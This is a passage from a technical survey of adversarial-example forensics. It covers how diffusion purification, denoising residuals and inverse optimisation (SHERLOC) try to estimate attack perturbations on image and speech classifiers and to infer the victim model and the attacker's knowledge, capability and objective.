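Purification moved the images farther from the originals in every case. The residual's error as an estimate of δ equals the distance between the purified image and the original, and it was about three times the error of estimating δ as zero. The purified images were also less similar to the originals on a perceptual measure. Liu and Wei found the same increase in distance on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with uniform random noise in place of an attack.

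To see where the error comes from, let f be the purifier with its random draws fixed. Then

x′ − f(x′) = δ + [x − f(x)] − [f(x′) − f(x)]

The first bracket is the change the purifier would have made to the clean image, which does not depend on the attack. The second is the part of the attack's effect that survives purification. Liu and Wei found that, with the random draws fixed, inputs within a radius of about 1.0 around an image were mapped to within a radius of 0.24. The second bracket is therefore small, and nearly all of δ reaches the residual. But x̂ is about 3.6 from x under DDPM, so the first bracket must be about that long, more than three times the length of δ.

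Most of the first bracket is resampled detail. Once noise has hidden the texture of a dog's fur, the diffusion model fills in plausible fur, with hairs in different places. The residual is then the real hairs minus the invented ones, plus δ. When Liu and Wei purified the same image with different noise, the directions of change had an average correlation of only 0.22. If x̂ kept no trace of δ and the resampled detail were unrelated to δ, the cosine similarity between the DDPM residual and δ would be about 0.28.

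In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the second bracket pixel by pixel for filters, JPEG compression and diffusion purifiers. They randomly raised or lowered every value in an image by 16 brightness levels, purified the result, and compared it with the purified version of the unaltered image. They did this five times per image, each time averaging the outputs of random purifiers over ten runs. They classed a location as purified if its output never changed by more than two levels, and as smooth if its output always changed by more than that and in the same direction, whether the noise had brightened or darkened the pixel. They classed all other locations as sensitive.

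Smooth locations were more common than purified ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and more often push the pixel in a direction that does not depend on the sign of the added noise. Even at a purified location, the pixel returns only to its value in the purifier's output for the clean image, and diffusion purifiers changed clean images considerably.

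The evidence consists of maps with no percentages, and randomness may inflate the number of smooth locations for diffusion purifiers. All five comparisons use the same baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts them all in the same direction. If the differences were only random error, all five would have the same sign at about a third of locations, compared with one in sixteen if each comparison had its own baseline. The two-level threshold removes only the smaller errors.

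### How much noise to add

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, explain that too little noise leaves the perturbation in the image, while too much destroys what the image shows. Nie and colleagues look for the noise level in between that gives the best classification accuracy.

The best noise level for estimating δ depends on the pattern. Suppose the strength of one wave pattern, like a JPEG coefficient, follows a bell curve with standard deviation s across clean images. The defender adds noise with standard deviation σ, and an ideal diffusion model draws a plausible clean value given the noisy one. With w = s²/(s² + σ²), the residual contains a share 1 − w of the attack's change, plus a random error with standard deviation σ√(2w). The table gives results for a broad pattern, which varies a lot between photographs, and a fine one, which varies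 little.

| Noise σ | Broad (s = 100): share of δ | Error | Fine (s = 3): share of δ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 7 | 74% | 3.6 |
| 25 | 6% | 34 | 99% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 | 99.9% | 4.2 |

If the attack changes each pattern by 8, the residual gives a rough estimate for the fine pattern at any of these noise levels, but it is useless for the broad pattern. Low noise leaves the broad part of the attack in the purified image, while high noise puts it in the residual along with a much larger random change to the photograph. JPEG residuals miss the broad part of an attack for a similar reason.

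An investigator could purify the image many times and average the results. In this model, averaging reduces the errors at σ = 25 from 34 to 6 and from 4.2 to 3, but the broad pattern's residual still contains only 6% of the attack. Averaging also smooths the image, so it no longer looks like a realistic photograph and instead resembles the output of a denoiser trained on pixel error.

### Pulling the image back after heavy noise

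With heavy noise, a purified image can even come back as a different class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this purification error and try to prevent it by using the received image as a guide. During noise removal, each step becomes a mixture:

next image = (1 − w) · (diffusion model's step) + w · (x′ + u)

Here u is a random vector whose length lies between two chosen limits, κ_min and κ_max. The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases and drops to zero before denoising ends. The target lies in a ring around x′ because an image too close to x′ would contain the attack again.

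The method classified 44.23% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, compared with 42.15% for the best earlier purifier and 38.71% for DiffPure. It took 1.08 seconds per image, while the earlier purifier took 47 seconds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was highest at a noise level of 16, far higher than earlier methods could use, and accuracy on clean images barely changed as the noise increased.

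When Nguyen and colleagues continued the correction to the last step, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero because the diffusion model rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping earlier helped, but stopping too early lowered accuracy on clean images.

The correction limits the loss of image content but creates a new problem for estimating δ. The ring controls the distance between x′ and x̂, which is the length of the residual. If the final image stays in the ring, the estimated perturbation has a length between κ_min and κ_max whatever the attacker did, and even an unattacked photograph appears to contain a perturbation of length at least κ_min. The proof covers the image at the point where the correction stops, so the final distance may fall outside these limits. Because the correction acts while noise still hides the fine detail, it probably also puts large-scale parts of δ back into x̂, which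 removes them from the residual.

### Blur, patches and distortion

Suppose an attacker takes a row of pixels with an edge, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, and blurs it by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The result is 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, so δ is 0, 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0. Three averaging weights, the same at every pixel, fully describe the blur, but δ is non-zero only at the edge and would differ for another image.

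NAPPure, the method of Nan and colleagues, estimates such parameters together with the clean image. If the attacker's change is x′ = f(x, θ), it minimises

‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁φ(θ) + λ₂‖x′ − f(x, θ)‖²

The first term uses a diffusion model's denoiser D and is small if x looks like a real image. The second penalises large changes, and the third requires the estimated image and change to reproduce x′. θ is a grid of averaging weights for blur; the pattern, position and size for a patch; and the shift of each pixel for distortion. The algorithm starts from x = x′ and no change, then updates x and θ in turn for 500 steps.

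For an additive attack, θ is simply δ. For a fixed x, the best choice is

δ̂ = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · (x′ − x)

which is the residual, slightly shrunk. Nan and colleagues point out that without the penalty on θ the problem reduces to making x as likely as possible, as in earlier purifiers. The objective then no longer depends on x′ at all, and only the starting point connects the answer to the received image.

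They tested the method on 512 traffic signs and 512 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack. "Type known" means the defender knows which kind of change to look for.

| | Signs: DiffPure | Type known | Type unknown | CIFAR-10: DiffPure | Type known | Type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.5% | 86.9% | 76.2% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| Patch | 46.3% | 74.2% | 57.2% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
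| Distortion | 21.9% | 51.4% | 37.4% | 23.1% | 48.2% | 25.4% |
| Additive | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.4% | 79.1% | 82.8% | 76.6% |

Knowing the type of change helps most against distortion. When the type is unknown, the method fits all four kinds of change at once and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. This version did best when the attacker combined all four on traffic signs, reaching 54.5% accuracy compared with 30.0% for DiffPure.

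Label accuracy again doesn't show how close the estimated blur or distortion was to the real one. The estimate also depends on the penalties. In the distortion experiments, a low λ₁ let the method introduce new distortions, and a high λ₁ left some of the attacker's distortion in place. The method can estimate where a patch is, but the pixels under it are lost, so the diffusion model has to generate replacements. If a photo of a sign is slightly out of focus because of the camera, the method may sharpen it and report the blur as an attack.

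## Classifying estimated perturbations: speech attacks and victim models

Researchers who generate their own attacks have the clean inputs, so they can train a classifier on the true perturbations. For a suspicious file, they have only an estimate of the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele trained a separate classifier on JPEG residuals, and Souri and colleagues trained their recogniser together with the network that supplied its residuals. In *AdvEst*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) worked with speech and took a classifier trained on true perturbations and tested it on estimates.

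### Taking the speech out of an attacked recording

The victim model identifies which of about 6,000 known speakers is talking. A recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second, and the perturbation is a faint noise added to them, so x′ = x + δ holds as it does for images. Joshi and colleagues used FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM, PGD under three norms and CW under three norms. They kept only attacks that made the model misidentify the speaker, which left about 190,000 recordings for training and 10,500 for testing.

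Like the content of a photograph, the speech varies from one recording to the next and contains no information about the attack method. It is also much louder than the perturbation. Attacks on speaker recognition often have a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). At 30 decibels, the amplitude of the speech is about 32 times that of the perturbation δ, so a 3% error in reconstructing the speech is about as large as δ.

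The classifier turns a recording of any length into a short, fixed-length list of numbers, the attack's "signature", and uses this signature to identify the attack. Investigators can also compare two signatures directly, even if the attack that produced them has no name yet.

To estimate δ, Joshi and colleagues trained a denoiser that works on the waveform and subtracted its output from x′. Most speech denoisers target natural noise such as traffic, so the team tried several designs and chose a GAN that takes the attacked recording as input, because its residuals were the easiest to classify. Its training includes a loss that compares spectrograms of x̂ and x, measuring the strength of each frequency over time but ignoring phase, the position of a wave within its cycle. Phase affects the subtraction, and an error of only 2° at every frequency would leave a residual about as large as a perturbation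 at 30 decibels.

### Training on true perturbations, testing on estimates

The table compares four ways of training and testing the signature extractor. The last three columns give equal error rates. A system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where its false alarm rate equals its miss rate. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Attack named correctly | Same attack or different? (known attacks) | Same or different? (unknown attacks) | Is the attack new? |
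|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked speech | Attacked speech | 92.23% | 8.88% | 36.53% | 21.36% |
| True δ | True δ | 96.26% | 5.03% | 26.17% | 17.04% |
| Estimates | Estimates | 90.79% | 5.14% | 40.77% | 20.75% |
| True δ | Estimates | 96.30% | 5.14% | 29.01% | 9.06% |

An extractor trained on true perturbations classified attacks about as accurately from estimated perturbations as from true ones. The accuracies differed by 0.04 percentage points, or about four recordings in ten thousand.

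Oddly, matching the training data to the test data lowered accuracy. An extractor trained on estimates got 90.79% right, less than one trained on the unprocessed recordings. The estimates must contain the necessary information, since the other extractor could use it. For known attacks, the signatures also worked just as well for telling whether two recordings contained the same attack. Perhaps the network memorised leftover speech in the estimates, whereas with true perturbations it had to learn features of the attacks. Joshi and colleagues report a single result for each setup, so the gap might also shrink if they repeated the training.

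This experiment provides a check that REDRL lacks. The denoiser's losses did not involve the attack labels, and the extractor was not trained on the denoiser's output, so the two could not have learned to convey the labels through a signal absent from true perturbations. The estimates must therefore share with true perturbations the features that the extractor relies on.

An estimate may have those features even if its waveform has a large error. Bai and colleagues note that the input to speaker recognition systems of this kind is typically filterbank energies, which measure the strength of each frequency band. A perturbation and its negative have the same energies. If the signature extractor uses such features too, it would still score about 96% if every sign in the estimates were flipped. Joshi and colleagues do not report the waveform error.

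### New attacks and clean recordings

To test the system on unknown attacks, Joshi and colleagues left all CW attacks out of the training data for both networks. The system then had to decide whether an attack was new. Its equal error rate was 9.06% with estimated perturbations and 17.04% with true ones.

Joshi and colleagues suspect that this happens because denoisers usually do worse on noise that was not in their training data. A CW attack may therefore produce a distorted residual that looks unlike any known perturbation. If so, the system detects new attacks partly because it estimates their perturbations badly. This explanation fits the comparison of pairs of unknown attacks, where the estimates did slightly worse than true perturbations.

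The 9.06% also applies only if something else has already removed all clean recordings. With clean recordings in the test, the rate rose to 37.99%, which is not much better than guessing. With true perturbations it was 39.43%, which is hard to explain because the true perturbation of a clean recording is silence, and even a crude check for silence should have recognised those recordings. The high rate may therefore be due more to how the system scores novelty than to the difficulty of the task.

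More recent speech defences do not offer better estimates. Bai and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier protected speaker verification almost as well when it only added noise and never removed it. Their own defence mixes the recording with noise from a trained predictor:

x̂ = w₁x′ + w₂n

The residual x′ − x̂ is then (1 − w₁)x′ − w₂n, a mixture of the received recording and noise that the defender chose. With an optional diffusion denoiser, the output reaches a signal-to-distortion ratio of 21.14 decibels on attacked speech. Its error relative to the clean recording is therefore about 9% of the speech amplitude, nearly three times as large as a perturbation at 30 decibels.

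### Which speech model did the attacker use?

Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, later classified all eight attacks with 86.48% accuracy. They left out the denoiser to compare two classifier designs without interference, so the lower figure does not mean that performance declined from 96%. The other design, ECAPA-TDNN, scored 84.79%.

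Most of the confusion was between PGD under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The better classifier recognised 91.7% of the ℓ1 attacks but only 42.1% of the ℓ2 attacks, while ECAPA-TDNN recognised 74.4% and 54.0%. Averaged over the two attacks, their accuracies are close, at 67% and 64%, so the classifiers differ mainly in which label they assign to ambiguous attacks. A pure ℓ1 step changes one sample of the recording, while an ℓ2 step changes nearly all of them. Since the two attacks were often confused, the ℓ1 attacks here had probably spread out over many samples.

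For detection, they gave a classifier the perturbations estimated by the denoiser, and it separated attacked from clean recordings with an equal error rate of 6.34%. In a test with four attacks, they left each attack out of the classifier's training in turn and measured the error rate on it. The rate was 4.46% for FGSM, 5.12% and 9.50% for the two versions of PGD, and 14.68% for CW. The denoiser came from the 2022 work and had already been trained on FGSM and PGD, so those attacks were new only to the classifier.

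They also tried to identify which of four speaker identification networks the attacker had used. The classifier, trained on the attacked speech itself, was right 72.28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

| True victim | Named correctly | Mistaken for a (different) ResNet34 variant | Mistaken for ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightResNet34 | 81.1% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| ResNet34 | 54.7% | 43.8% | 1.5% |
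| SE-ResNet34 | 59.5% | 37.6% | 2.9% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 92.0% | 8.0% | – |

Three of the victim models are variants of the same network, and nearly all of the classifier's errors are confusions among them. The classifier is also a LightResNet34, and of the three variants, it did best on attacks against its own architecture. That may be a coincidence, but using a different classifier would have ruled it out.

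### Parsing the victim model from image attacks

Yao and colleagues try to recover a finer description of the victim, which they call model parsing. They built image classifiers that differ in four attributes:

- architecture (ResNet9, ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG11 or VGG13)
- kernel size, the width of the network's filters (3, 5 or 7 pixels)
- activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output (ReLU, tanh or ELU)
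- weight sparsity, the share of weights that pruning has set to zero (0%, 37.5% or 62.5%)

This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 victim models. Yao and colleagues attacked them with seven methods, some under two norms. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and Tiny ImageNet, for which they used only ResNet18.

The attributes can leave traces because the attacker computes the gradient backwards through every layer. For instance, an inactive ReLU unit passes no gradient back, while a tanh unit always passes some.

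The parsing network has four convolutional layers, about 150,000 weights and a separate output for each attribute. Yao and colleagues kept it small and unlike the victim models to avoid biasing it towards victims with a similar architecture. They trained it on attacks made from 80% of the images and tested it on attacks made from the rest.

For use on attacked images, they put a perturbation estimation network (PEN) in front. It takes x′ and outputs δ̂ directly. The two networks train together on the loss

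L = mean|δ̂ − δ| + Σᵢ CEᵢ

where CEᵢ is the cross-entropy for attribute i. PEN does not start from scratch. The code page of the MSU OPTML Group, the Michigan State University lab behind the project, identifies its starting point as the denoising-only model from the CDD-RED experiments. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned it on perturbation error alone before training it together with the parser.

This loss has the same loophole as REDRL's, because PEN's output can encode faint information about the victim with little penalty. Good results therefore don't prove that δ̂ resembles δ. Yao and colleagues don't report the perturbation error. They also don't run PEN's estimates through a parser trained only on true perturbations, so it is unknown whether the AdvEst result carries over to images.

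### Gradients carry more of the model than queries

The table shows accuracy for ResNet9 victims on CIFAR-10, averaged over kernel size, activation function and sparsity. Random guessing would be 33% accurate. The ℓ∞ budget for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square is 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
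| PGD ℓ∞ | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| PGD ℓ2 | 53.4% | 82.6% | 99.6% |
| CW | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| AutoAttack ℓ∞ | 74.8% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| AutoAttack ℓ2 | 56.3% | 86.9% | 99.95% |
| NES | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| ZO-signSGD | 42.5% | 61.2% | 84.9% |
| Square ℓ∞ | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| Square ℓ2 | 36.2% | 42.3% | 44.1% |

The true perturbation reveals the attributes almost completely for every attack that uses the victim's gradient. This holds even for FGSM, although Goebel and colleagues' classifier often confused FGSM's victim models when it used co-occurrence matrices. PGD and AutoAttack reveal slightly more under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, probably because an ℓ2 step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

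NES and ZO-signSGD have no access to the gradient, so they estimate it by querying the model with slightly altered images, using ten queries per estimate here. With ten random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the estimate's cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically about √(10/3072), or 0.06. However, the attacks run for up to 500 steps and the random errors partly average out, which may be why the parser still reaches 83% to 85%.

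Square searches at random, and the victim model affects only which changes the attack keeps, so accuracy in identifying the victim stays near 44% even with the true perturbation. Using PEN's estimate instead barely lowers that accuracy, but it was already low.

### Small perturbations are informative but hard to estimate

Yao and colleagues write that stronger attacks are easier to parse. This holds for attacked images and mostly for estimated perturbations, but not for true perturbations. The next table shows PGD under ℓ2 against ResNet18. The second column converts each budget into the root-mean-square change it allows, in brightness levels.

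| Dataset and budget | Change per value | Attacked image | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.15 | 46.4% | 70.2% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 2.30 | 60.9% | 84.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 4.60 | 77.1% | 92.1% | 98.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.58 | 35.6% | 35.7% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.15 | 35.5% | 54.6% | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 | 2.30 | 43.5% | 88.8% | 99.6% |

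For the weakest attack on Tiny ImageNet, the parser identifies the victim model almost perfectly from the true perturbation δ but barely beats guessing from the attacked image, even with PEN, so the difficulty lies entirely in estimating δ. A Tiny ImageNet image has four times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ2 budget allows only half the change per value. At equal change per value, the gap between the datasets is much smaller. CW perturbations are also small, which explains why PEN recovers less from them than from any other gradient attack in the ResNet9 table.

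Step size has a minor effect. Under ℓ∞, accuracy on PEN's estimates for ResNet9 rose from 76% to 90% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 12/255, then fell to 87% at 16/255. The attacks at the two largest budgets both used ten steps of 2/255, so fewer pixels could reach the limit at 16/255. In a separate test at 8/255, larger steps made true perturbations slightly easier to classify. Changing the number of steps between training and testing had little effect, with accuracy between 93.5% and 95.1% for every combination of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps.

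### Recognising attributes or recognising networks

When the parser also predicted the architecture, Yao and colleagues measured how often each attribute was correct and how often all four were. These are their CIFAR-10 results for PGD with ε = 8/255 and CW with c = 1.

| | PGD ℓ∞: true | PGD ℓ∞: estimated | CW: true | CW: estimated | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 96.1% | 84.6% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 20% |
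| Activation function | 95.3% | 85.0% | 94.8% | 58.8% | 33% |
| Kernel size | 97.6% | 88.2% | 98.1% | 69.8% | 33% |
| Weight sparsity | 80.0% | 63.9% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 33% |
| All four | 73.1% | 46.1% | 79.3% | 19.4% | 0.7% |

An investigator working from estimated perturbations would get the full description right in nearly half of PGD cases and about one in five CW cases. On CIFAR-100, these rates fall to 37% and 9%.

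These tests use new images but the same 135 trained networks, one for each combination of attributes. The parser could therefore score well by learning to recognise each network individually, without learning how an attribute, such as a 5-pixel kernel, affects gradients in general. Yao and colleagues do not report the obvious test, which would be to train another network with the same attributes from a different random start and see whether the parser still describes it correctly.

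Two of their results support this concern. When they trained the parser on attacks against one architecture and tested it on another, with the same choices for the other three attributes, accuracy fell quickly. Training on several architectures restored accuracy for those architectures, but this does not help with one the defender has never seen. Sparsity was also the hardest attribute to infer. Pruning removes a network's smallest weights, so the pruned versions are probably similar to the unpruned one, and a parser that recognises individual networks would probably confuse them.

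### Attacks the parser has not seen

Yao and colleagues also trained the parser on one attack and tested it on another. It was most accurate when the two attacks were similar. Training on PGD under ℓ∞ also worked for FGSM and for AutoAttack under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 attacks and CW formed a second such group, and NES and ZO-signSGD formed a third. Training on four attacks together improved accuracy on every attack except Square. The pattern was the same with PEN's estimates. A parser trained at one budget also became less accurate as the test attacks' budget moved further from it.

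Adversarially trained victims, which learn from attacked images, were much harder to parse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to these networks' smaller input gradients. That can't be the whole reason, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so halving every entry leaves the perturbation unchanged. Robust networks may also have gradients that resemble each other more.

### Attacks computed on a different model

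In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the deployed model computes δ on her own network and hopes that it also works on the target. The task is the same as ordinary parsing, and the parser describes her network because the target was not used to compute δ. In a test with 27 versions of ResNet9, the correct description was the most common answer.

The test showed a trade-off for the attacker. Perturbations computed on ReLU networks tended to fail on networks with tanh or ELU, and the parser rarely confused ReLU with either. Perturbations transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, which the parser often confused. When two networks have similar gradients, an attack on one works on the other and looks much the same. Attack methods designed to transfer were only slightly harder to parse. For one such method, which varies the input at each step, the parser's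 accuracy on estimated perturbations at 8/255 was 81.9%, compared with 83.2% for PGD.

A defender could respond by switching to a network unlike the attacker's. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under attack was 0% when the attacked model was the same network the attacker had used. It was 10.9% for a model with a different sparsity, 31.2% with a different kernel size, 50.1% with a different activation function and 66.3% with all three changed. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 91%. The protection lasts only until the attacker computes new perturbations on a network similar to the replacement.

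## What a known perturbation leaves open about the attacker (Choi et al., 2026)

Even a defender who has the exact perturbation may not be able to tell what kind of attacker made it. *SHERLOC*, by Soyon Choi, Scott Alfeld and Meiyi Ma, is an attempt to find out. It describes an attacker by three components:

- knowledge, the model she believes she is attacking
- capability, the changes she can make to an input and what they cost her
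- objective, the effect she wants to have on the model's output

The method searches for components that would make the observed perturbation the attacker's best choice. This is an inverse optimisation problem. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) defines inverse optimisation as finding the parameters of an optimisation problem that make observed decisions optimal. Researchers use the same approach to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they take.

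SHERLOC assumes that the defender knows the clean inputs. She can then compute the perturbation δ = x′ − x exactly, whereas all the other methods have to estimate it. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, the source of much of SHERLOC's mathematics, assume that the defender never sees x, and remark that if she did, she could undo the attack. SHERLOC therefore suits investigations after the fact, such as when an insurer obtains an applicant's true records months after he lied on the form.

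### The best attack on a linear model

The main theorem concerns a linear model, which predicts Mx from an input x. A perturbation δ shifts the predictions by Mδ, and the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible within her budget:

maximise (Mδ)ᵀW(Mδ) subject to δᵀCδ ≤ c²

The matrix M represents the attacker's knowledge. C and c together represent her capability, where C determines how much changing each feature counts against her budget c. W represents her objective because it determines how much she cares about errors in each output.

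Alfeld and colleagues solved this problem exactly. Write W = VᵀV and C = GᵀG, and let u = Gδ/c. The budget then requires u to have length at most 1, and the damage becomes c²‖VMG⁻¹u‖². The best u is the direction that the matrix VMG⁻¹ stretches most, known as its leading right singular vector s₁. Converting back gives

δ = cG⁻¹s₁

The perturbation −δ does as much damage as δ. The clean input does not appear in the formula, so the attacker makes the same change to every input, apart from the sign.

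### Two attackers with the same perturbation

Theorem 3.2 in *SHERLOC* states that, for a linear model and any attack, one can fix any two of the three components and choose the third so that the attack is optimal. Suppose the model has two features and two outputs, and each output equals the corresponding feature (M is the identity). Both attackers below know this. A perturbation changes the features by a and b.

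| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage she maximises | 4a² + b² | a² + b² |
| Budget | a² + b² ≤ 1 | a² + 9b² ≤ 1 |
| Best perturbation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Best perturbation if she cannot change the first feature | (0, 1) | (0, 0.33) |
| Best perturbation if the first output is only 0.4 times its feature | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Attacker A changes only the first feature because she cares most about the first output. Attacker B cares equally about both outputs but finds the second feature hard to change. Both produce the perturbation (1, 0), so we can't tell them apart from it, although they would react differently to a change in the model.

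The proof works backwards from the formula. It starts with any matrix B whose leading right singular vector is Gδ/c, and then makes VMG⁻¹ equal to B:

- If the objective is free, set V = BGM⁻¹.
- If the knowledge is free, set M = V⁻¹BG.

If the capability is free, the proof instead sets C = MᵀWM. Each perturbation then uses an amount of the budget equal to the damage it does, so all perturbations that use the whole budget, including the observed one, are equally good for the attacker.

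When the capability is fixed, the theorem can apply only to perturbations that use the whole budget, because the best attack always does. Under the construction for C, δ only ties for best, but adding a small penalty to every direction except that of δ breaks the tie, and the conclusion still holds.

A more important restriction, stated in the proof, is that the construction for the objective needs M to be invertible. The model must therefore have as many outputs as features. Suppose the model outputs one number, 2a + b, and both features are equally hard to change. W is then a single positive number, and the best perturbation is proportional to (2, 1) for any value of W. An observed perturbation of (1, 0) would rule out this combination of knowledge and capability. Most classifiers have far fewer outputs than features, so a perturbation can reveal more than the theorem implies.

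This ambiguity is separate from the ambiguity in splitting x′ into x and δ, because here the defender already has δ. Thaker and colleagues' recovery conditions don't remove it either, because they concern the type of attack and not the reasons for the attack.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about behaviour in general. Observers cannot uniquely split an agent's behaviour into what it wants and how it plans, even if they prefer simple explanations or watch the agent in more environments. In the example above, changing the model would distinguish A from B only because both attackers optimise perfectly. An attacker who leaves the second feature alone may instead be bad at finding attacks, and SHERLOC has no component to account for that.

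### Reconstructing behaviour and recovering the attacker

Choi and colleagues distinguish reconstruction, which means finding some attacker who would have produced the observed attacks, from recovery, which means finding the true attacker's knowledge, capability and objective. The theorem shows that successful reconstruction does not imply recovery.

To choose among the attackers that fit, SHERLOC uses a prior, the defender's initial guess about the attacker. For a linear model, it solves

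minimise ‖δ − δ_opt‖² + λ(‖M − M₀‖² + ‖C − C₀‖² + ‖W − W₀‖²)

where δ_opt is the best perturbation for an attacker with components M, C and W. In the version of the paper from March 2026, M₀ is the defender's actual model, C₀ and W₀ are identity matrices, and λ is 0.1. The outer problem adjusts the attacker, and the inner one works out what that attacker would do. For linear models, the formula above solves the inner problem directly.

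In the two-feature example, this prior describes an attacker who has no preference between the features. If she cares even very slightly more about the first output, (1, 0) becomes her best perturbation, and this change incurs almost no penalty. The fitted attacker would therefore reproduce the attack exactly while resembling neither A nor B. The observed perturbation shows only the direction in which to adjust the prior, not the size of the adjustment.

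The March version scores an inferred attacker by how much she improves on the prior:

1 − (error of the inferred attacker) / (error of the prior attacker)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the prior, and a negative score is worse than the prior. The "error" in the formula is the distance between an attacker's best perturbation and the true attacker's, so the score measures only reconstruction, although Choi and colleagues introduced it as evidence that the inferred components closely match the true ones. The November 2026 revision scores reconstruction and the recovery of individual components separately, again with 1 for a perfect match.

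### Results for linear and polynomial models

In the November results, reconstruction scores were almost always 0.95 or higher for both linear and polynomial models. Recovery scores varied much more. For linear models, the capability score fell from 1.00 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, even when the defender had additional prior knowledge. With sixteen features, SHERLOC could therefore predict what the attacker would do but learned almost nothing about her capability.

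Counting unknowns suggests why. With d features, the budget δᵀCδ ≤ c² depends on d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 3 for two features and 136 for sixteen. A perturbation supplies only d numbers, so even a defender who knew the model and the objective would still have to guess 1 number with two features and 120 with sixteen.

Observing more attacks on the same model does not close this gap for the linear attacker described above, because she adds either δ or −δ to every input. Choi and colleagues expected a series of attacks to identify the attacker better than a single one. That is plausible if the model's response to a change depends on the input, or if the defender changes the model between attacks.

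Polynomial classifiers of degree 2, which use squares and products of the features as well as the features themselves, are models of that kind. SHERLOC recovered both capability and objective almost perfectly for them. A simplified case shows how the extra information can arise. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a score whose gradient at the clean input is g, and her budget is δᵀCδ ≤ 1, small enough for the gradient to stay about constant. Her best perturbation then satisfies

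C⁻¹g = (g · δ)δ

A defender who knows g and δ can compute the right-hand side and so learn what C⁻¹ does to one vector. With a linear score, g is the same at every input, so each new attack repeats the same equation. With a quadratic score, g varies with the input, and d attacks with independent gradients determine C. For example, attacker B chooses (1, 0) when the gradient is (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) when it is (0, 1). The two resulting equations give C⁻¹ a diagonal of 1 and 1/9, so the costs are 1 and 9, as in the table.

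This calculation assumes that the defender already knows the model and the objective. The polynomial results are more impressive because SHERLOC recovered the objective too, but they also depend on knowing the clean inputs and on the attacker choosing near-optimal perturbations.

### Defending with the wrong attacker

An inferred attacker can be useful even when it is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared defences built around the attackers that SHERLOC inferred with defences built around the true ones. By their summary, the inferred attackers gave about 90% to 100% of the improvement in robustness that the true ones gave, but individual results varied more. For defences based on the attacker's objective, the share ranged from 72% to 105%, where a share above 100% means that the defence did better with the inferred attacker than with the true one. The results for defences based on the attacker's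 capability had no clear interpretation.

If a defence only has to withstand the perturbations the true attacker would choose, it can be designed against any attacker who would choose the same ones. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) gives an example from outside security. An algorithm inferred the parameters of decision-makers who respond to electricity-style spot prices. In two of three cases some inferred values differed from the true ones, but the inferred values still led to the same decisions, including at prices that were not in the algorithm's data.

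But the agreement has to hold in the situation the defence creates. If the defender of the two-feature model starts verifying the first feature, attacker A changes the second by 1 and does damage of 1, by her own measure. Attacker B can change the second feature by only 1/3, which does damage of 0.11. A defender who mistook A for B would conclude that checking one feature had nearly solved the problem.

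A defender may not need to infer the attacker's objective. Alfeld and colleagues choose the defence that minimises the damage from the worst possible attacker, whatever her target or loss function. In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts Friday's and Saturday's stock prices from Wednesday's and Thursday's, and has time to verify only one of the two inputs. With an attack budget of 1, the worst-case loss is 3.8 if the forecaster verifies Wednesday's price and 3.25 if the forecaster verifies Thursday's. Their formula gives about 6.9 if the forecaster verifies neither. On models of ten real futures markets, verifying the best single day cut the worst-case loss by 78% to 97%.

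A defender who plans for the worst case needs to know the attacker's capability, because the worst case depends on what the attacker can change. Of the attacker's components, SHERLOC recovered capability worst for linear models with many features. The good results for defences based on the objective are therefore of limited help to this defender. It would be more useful to know how well a defence works with an inferred capability.

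### From simple models to deep networks

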